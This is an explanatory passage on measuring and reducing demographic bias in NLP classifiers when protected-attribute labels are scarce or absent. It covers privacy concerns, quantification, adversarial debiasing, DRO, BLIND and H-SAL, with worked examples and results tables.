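Someone who leaves the ethnicity question blank may not want the company to know the answer. If software guesses it from their surname and address, the company has a sensitive record that the person never agreed to and may not know about. Wang and colleagues note that the GDPR restricts data "revealing" ethnic origin, so a guess linked to a named person may need the same legal justification as a recorded answer. Kallus and colleagues found that guesses generally determine a gap between groups precisely only when they are nearly always right. This strengthens the privacy objection, because the most accurate guesses are also the most intrusive.

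Guessing can also assign people identities they reject. A tool that can only label people "man" or "woman" is wrong about every non-binary person, however accurate it is for everyone else. If people never see the label a tool gave them, they can't correct it as they could a form they filled in themselves.

One answer is to limit claims to what the labels measure. A forum can report that its classifier flags harmless comments more often when they are in African American English, without labelling any author as Black. Wang and colleagues give a similar example from facial analysis, where researchers labelled skin type instead of race. For some questions, perceived identity is the right thing to measure. An employer who discriminates based on a name, for example, is reacting to the identity the name suggests.

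Another answer is to keep only group totals. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates how many members of a group a set contains and doesn't need a correct label for each person. If a guesser is right about 90% of women and wrong about 10% of men, a simple correction is:

number of women = (number of guessed women − 0.1 × total) / (0.9 − 0.1)

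Of the 76 surgeons whom the classifier recognises, the guesser would label about 17.2 as women on average, and the correction gives (17.2 − 7.6)/0.8 = 12 women. Of the 24 it misses, the guesser would label about 8.8 as women on average, and the correction gives (8.8 − 2.4)/0.8 = 8 women. The women's TPR is therefore 12/20 = 0.60, and the company can delete the individual guesses. But the software still has to process each person's text, and the correction fails if the guesser's error rates differ between recognised and missed surgeons.

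A company could send its decisions to an independent body that holds the demographic data and returns only the gap between groups, so the company never sees the labels. This protects applicants from misuse of the labels by the company, but they have to trust the independent body instead. That body would also need a lawful reason to hold the data and a way to match its records to the applicants.

Encrypted computation reduces the need for that trust. In a simplified version, each applicant records "woman" as 1 or "man" as 0, then splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 58 and −57 for a woman. The employer gets one number and an auditor gets the other. Each adds up its numbers for the recognised surgeons, and the sum of the two totals is the number of women among them. This doesn't reveal anyone's answer unless the employer and the auditor share their lists.

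The researchers who studied the politicians' tweets consider such methods hard to use because all users would have to be online at the same time. A single count like this one avoids that problem because each applicant sends the numbers only once. But it relies on real answers instead of guesses, so refusals can bias the result as they do in an ordinary survey.

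## Can bias be reduced with few labels or none?

Recorded labels are scarce and guessed ones can mislead, so researchers have looked for methods that need few recorded labels or none. A few thousand labels are often enough for training. Methods that use no labels are much less predictable, and users can't tell whether these methods have worked.

### Labelling a small part of the data

In ordinary adversarial debiasing, every training text has both a task label and a protected-attribute label. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, pointed out that the task classifier and the adversary can learn from different texts:

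combined loss = task loss on all texts − λ × adversary's loss on the texts with protected-attribute labels

This assumes that the labelled texts reveal the attribute in the same ways as the unlabelled texts. That should hold if the labelled texts are a random sample, but people who volunteer their gender may write differently from people who don't.

The researchers hid the dialect labels of some of the 100,000 training tweets in Moji. With 10,000 labels left, the trade-off between accuracy and the TPR gap was hard to distinguish from the one with all 100,000. With 1,000 labels, the method still narrowed the gap, but accuracy was lower at any given gap.

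They also trained a hate speech classifier on about 31,000 tweets, with the author's age as the protected attribute. Age labels for only 0.1% of the tweets, or about 31, worked almost as well as a full set. An adversary can learn very little about age from so few tweets, so some of the improvement may come from the way an adversary disturbs training, even if its labels are wrong. Repeating the experiment with random ages would help settle this.

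When labels are few, it also matters which texts are labeled. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) found that "remarkably small datasets" were enough to train an adversary, and that a sample balanced between the groups worked much better than a random one.

Linear erasure can also work with few labels. Shao and colleagues repeated their tests of SAL on tweets, using dialect labels for only a random sample of 5,000 of the 100,000 training tweets. The table shows the TPR gap in percentage points, averaged over ten such samples.

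| Share of happy tweets in African American English | No correction | SAL, all labels | SAL, 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| 60% | 22 | 9 | 9 |
| 70% | 31 | 11 | 12 |
| 80% | 40 | 18 | 17 |

SAL lost at most one point of accuracy. With the same 5,000 labels, INLP, which trains one probe after another, fell to 57–59% accuracy, not far above chance. SAL probably did better because it only has to estimate how each number in the representation varies with dialect. A probe trained on few examples can find accidental patterns, which INLP then removes along with useful information.

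Such experiments use more labels than the number in the training set suggests. Han and colleagues hid labels only in the training set. They used another 8,000 labelled tweets to find the values of λ that gave the smallest gaps, so even the version with 1,000 training labels used 9,000 labels before the final test.

### Borrowing labels from another dataset

A developer whose dataset has no labels for a protected attribute may be able to use labels from another dataset. Leteno and colleagues train a small attribute model to predict gender on a different dataset, then freeze it. They then train the occupation classifier with a penalty that pushes its representation of each biography to be independent of the attribute model's.

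The method measures dependence by comparing real pairs of representations with shuffled ones. A real pair consists of the occupation and gender representations of the same biography. A shuffled pair takes them from different biographies, which breaks any link between them. If the occupation representation is unrelated to gender, the collections of real and shuffled pairs look alike. The Wasserstein distance measures their difference as the least work needed to turn one collection into the other, as if each were a pile of earth.

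The calculation is easy with yes-or-no answers in place of representations. Suppose a classifier labels 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women as surgeons. The real pairs are 40 of "man, yes", 10 of "man, no", 10 of "woman, yes" and 40 of "woman, no". Shuffling gives 25 of each on average. Matching that would mean changing 30 of the 100 real pairs, so the distance is 0.30 if each change counts as 1. The distance would be zero if the classifier said "yes" equally often for men and women.

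A third network estimates the distance, because a representation contains hundreds of numbers and counting pairs is impractical. This network learns to give real pairs higher scores than shuffled ones, with a limit on how sharply its scores can change. The difference between the two average scores is the estimate, and the occupation classifier learns to make it smaller.

Using predicted gender in place of real gender weakens the result. Leteno and colleagues proved a limit on how much, which in the units of the example is:

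dependence on true gender ≤ dependence on predicted gender + 2 × attribute model's error rate

With two groups, dependence cannot exceed 0.5, so the limit is useful only if the attribute model is wrong less than 25% of the time.

They tested the method on Bias in Bios with several sources of gender labels:

| Source of gender labels | Attribute model's accuracy | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
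| None (no correction) | – | 82.3% | 14.9 |
| 1% of the training biographies | 99.0% | 82.4% | 11.0 |
| 8,640 synthetic sentences | 98.1% | 82.2% | 11.1 |
| 2,700 generated descriptions of people | 98.4% | 82.4% | 11.1 |
| Generated descriptions without gendered words | 75.3% | 82.5% | 13.2 |
| The same, with domain adaptation | 98.0% | 82.4% | 11.3 |

Borrowed labels worked as well as labels from the biographies, as long as the attribute model was accurate. Deleting gendered words from the descriptions made them less like the biographies, and the attribute model became unreliable. Domain adaptation fixed this by adding a second penalty, on the distance between the model's representations of the descriptions and of the biographies, so the model has to rely on features the two datasets share. This step needs the biographies but not their gender labels, and it assumes that the same features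 indicate the same gender in both datasets.

Gender in these biographies is an easy case for borrowed labels, because pronouns mean the same thing in every dataset. Leteno and colleagues did not test borrowed labels for dialect, because they lacked a second dataset with suitable labels. With Moji's own dialect labels, their method cut the true positive rate (TPR) gap from 38.8 to 8.6 points and raised accuracy from 72.3% to 75.2%.

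Han and colleagues tried a harder transfer. They trained an adversary on a hate speech dataset that recorded the race of the people who wrote the texts as "white" or "other", then used it to correct a sentiment classifier on Moji. Some of the resulting models halved the gap with little loss of accuracy, but 1,000 dialect labels from Moji itself gave a better trade-off than the whole hate speech dataset. Leteno and colleagues warn that a poor transfer could, in theory, make a classifier less fair.

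### Protecting whoever is served worst

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) applied to fairness, uses no protected-attribute labels from any source. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training texts. DRO minimises the average loss under the least favourable weighting of those texts:

minimise over models: [maximum over weightings Q of the average loss under Q]

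The developer limits how far Q can move from equal weights. In a simple version, no text may have more than five times its normal weight, so the worst Q puts all its weight on the 20% of texts with the highest loss. Any group that makes up at least 20% of the data must have an average loss no higher than the average for those texts, so DRO can protect such a group even if nobody has identified it.

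DRO gives more weight to texts with high loss, so it helps a disadvantaged group only to the extent that its texts have high loss. In the surgeon example, the classifier misses 16 men and 8 women. If training triples the weight of every missed surgeon, two thirds of the extra weight goes to men, and women's share of the total weight rises only from 20% to 24%. Reweighting with gender labels would raise it to 50%.

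Wrong task labels make this worse. Suppose the data also contain 12 dentists labelled "surgeon". A good classifier predicts "dentist" for them, which training counts as 12 errors. Women now account for only 8 of the 36 texts that receive extra weight, and training pushes the classifier to label dentists as surgeons. DRO can't distinguish a misclassified surgeon from a dentist with the wrong label, because both have a high loss. In their survey of fairness without complete demographic data, Wang and colleagues name this sensitivity to outliers and noise as a weakness of DRO.

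Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use a second network to weight the training examples. It takes each example's features and task label as input and learns to raise the classifier's weighted loss, while the classifier learns to lower it. The second network has to find recognisable kinds of example on which the classifier does badly, so it should be less likely to give scattered mistakes high weight. The method improved results for the worst-served protected groups on several datasets, but these contained tabular data, not text.

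Systematic label errors could still mislead it. If the people who rated a set of comments often marked harmless ones in African American English as toxic, a classifier that labelled them correctly would appear to fail on a recognisable kind of text. The second network would then raise the weight of those comments and train the classifier to repeat the raters' mistakes. Sure, a later method that Wang and colleagues describe, raises weights only where the error rate is significantly high, which helps with random label errors but not with systematic ones.

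These methods can improve results for the worst-served group without narrowing the gap between groups. If recognition rates rise from 60% to 65% for women and from 80% to 90% for men, the TPR gap grows from 20 to 25 points. An employer might still prefer this outcome to levelling down, since both groups do better. Wang and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether improving worst-case results also narrows the gap.

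### Giving easy examples less weight

*BLIND* starts from the idea that a classifier finds some texts easy because it can take a shortcut, such as guessing "nurse" from signs that someone is a woman. A helper model sees the classifier's representation of a text, but not the task, and predicts whether the classifier will get the text right. If the helper predicts the outcome correctly and confidently, training gives the text less weight:

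weight = (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the probability that the helper assigned to the actual outcome, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, a text's weight is 0.01 if s is 0.9 and 0.16 if s is 0.6, so the less predictable text counts 16 times as much.

The researchers tested this on Bias in Bios and on tweets from the same collection as Moji. The table gives their results for BERT. Just Train Twice is an earlier method that trains one model, then trains another with extra weight on the texts the first got wrong. The method in the last row uses the same weighting as *BLIND*, but its helper predicts the protected attribute.

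| Method | Attribute labels needed | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: TPR gap | Bios: accuracy | Bios: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 77.9% | 26.7 | 86.4% | 13.6 |
| *BLIND* | None | 76.1% | 24.0 | 82.6% | 13.7 |
| Just Train Twice | To choose settings | 76.7% | 19.4 | 84.6% | 13.6 |
| Weighting by attribute | For training | 76.2% | 12.4 | 83.4% | 12.2 |

On the tweets, *BLIND* narrowed the gap by less than three points, while the version with labels more than halved it. On the biographies, *BLIND* lowered accuracy by almost four points and did not narrow the gap. It did improve some other measures, such as the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women, which fell from 0.81 to 0.69.

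Giving less weight to texts that are easy to classify can discard useful evidence. A biography that describes years of patient care, for example, is easy because it contains strong evidence.

The helper was also weak. It was right about 85% of the time on the biographies, but the classifier was right about that often too, so a helper that always predicted success would have done about as well. The helper correctly predicted success for 95% of the biographies the classifier got right, but predicted failure for only 33% of those the classifier got wrong. *BLIND* therefore mostly reduces the weight of texts the classifier already handles well. A text with the wrong task label usually keeps its weight, so *BLIND* can fit label noise much as DRO does.

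### Learning from self-descriptions

Some platforms have no demographic records but do have profiles in which users describe themselves. H-SAL, which Shao and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses these profiles in place of labels. SAL finds the directions in which a text's representation varies most with a recorded attribute. H-SAL finds the directions in which it varies most with the representation of the author's profile:

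Ω = average of (text representation × profile representationᵀ)

Singular value decomposition of Ω ranks the shared directions, and H-SAL removes the top k from the text representation. The developer needs profiles only for this step, so the finished classifier also works for authors without profiles.

H-SAL assumes that whatever a text shares with its author's profile concerns the person and not the task, and that the profile reflects the protected attribute. If users from one country write in a recognisable style but their profiles contain nothing related to the country, H-SAL may leave that style in place.

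Shao and colleagues give a formula that shows how strong these links must be. If a feature of the text has a correlation of a with a feature of the profile, which in turn has a correlation of b with the attribute, and all the correlations are positive or zero, the text feature's correlation with the attribute is at least:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When a and b are both 0.8, this gives 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. When both are 0.7, it gives slightly less than zero, so the text feature may have no connection with the attribute.

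The researchers tested H-SAL on four Stack Exchange communities, where users answer each other's questions about programming (StackOverflow), mathematics, computers (SuperUser) and the English language. The task was to predict whether an answer had received enough votes to count as helpful, given its text and the question's title. No user appeared in both the training and test data. The next table gives the results for the users' country, averaged over BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Because each community has five countries, the gap is measured as twice the standard deviation of the countries' true positive rates.

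| Community | Gap, no correction | Gap, SAL with country labels | Gap, H-SAL | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, SAL | Accuracy, H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0% | 60.9% | 57.1% |
| SuperUser | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 63.4% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 59.3% | 59.5% | 57.8% |

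On StackOverflow and Mathematics, H-SAL narrowed the gap more than the method with labels did. The drop in accuracy is larger than it looks, because half of the answers were helpful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On Mathematics, the classifier's advantage over guessing fell by more than a third, from 11.0 percentage points to 7.1.

Part of H-SAL's lead comes from removing more directions. It removed 50, while SAL removed as many as there were groups, which is five for country. When H-SAL also removed five, its gap was smaller than SAL's on StackOverflow (3.2 against 3.4) but larger on Mathematics (8.4 against 7.1) and SuperUser (3.7 against 3.0). Removing 50 random directions left a gap of 10.8 on StackOverflow, so the profiles did help find the right ones. Profiles also make it possible to remove more than five directions, which is itself an advantage.

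The average for the English community hides large differences between models. H-SAL reduced BERT's gap from 13.0 to 6.3 points but increased Llama's from 6.5 to 10.9. The English community was the smallest, and one country had only 118 entries in the test set, so chance may explain much of the difference.

H-SAL and SAL did about equally well on user reputation, and both cut the StackOverflow gap from 8.6 points to 0.3 or less. SAL did clearly better on user activity in the English community, with a gap of 3.6 points compared with 6.5 for H-SAL. H-SAL had the smallest gap in all four communities when the researchers grouped users by similar display names.

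The evidence is weakest for gender, the only one of these attributes that is plainly protected. Country here means where users say they live, not their national origin. H-SAL increased the gender gap from 0.3 to 1.5 points on StackOverflow, but reduced it from 2.8 to 1.4 on Mathematics, 11.6 to 10.4 on SuperUser and 9.9 to 9.5 on English. The SuperUser test set had 188 entries for each gender, about half of them helpful answers, so the standard error of that gap is around seven points. The researchers guessed gender by matching display names to lists of baby names in England and Wales since 1996. Many users were born earlier or come from elsewhere, and errors in guessed labels can distort a gap in either direction.

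### Checking whether the gap has closed

All these researchers tested their methods on texts that each had a protected-attribute label, even if some of the labels were guesses. A company without labels can't do this. Suppose it applies a label-free method and its classifier now recognises 80 of 100 surgeons instead of 76. The company can't tell from this total whether the TPR gap has shrunk or grown. If the four extra surgeons are women, the gap has fallen from 20 points to zero. If they are men, the men's rate has risen to 68/80 = 0.85 and the gap has grown to 25 points.

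The only exception is a classifier that makes almost no mistakes. If it misses 2 of 100 surgeons, a group of 20 of those surgeons can include at most 2 misses, so the gap in miss rate between that group and the other 80 can't exceed 10 percentage points. If it misses 24, the gap can be as large as 95 points.

Labels also matter before the final test, because most methods have a setting that controls how strong the correction is. Leteno and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy and fairness on a validation set. Shao and colleagues removed 50 directions because that narrowed the gaps most in their experiments. *BLIND* used the strongest settings that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy, a rule that requires no labels. But a company that followed this rule on the biographies with BERT would have lost almost four points of accuracy without reducing the TPR gap, and without labels it would not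 have known that the gap had not narrowed.

For this reason, *BLIND*'s ethics statement warns of false confidence and recommends collecting a small validation set with demographic labels. With 100 surgeons of each gender and the rates from the surgeon example, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points. That is precise enough to detect a 20-point gap, but not to tell whether a correction has reduced it to 10 points or to zero. An organisation that can collect only a few thousand labels should therefore reserve enough for testing before it uses any for training.
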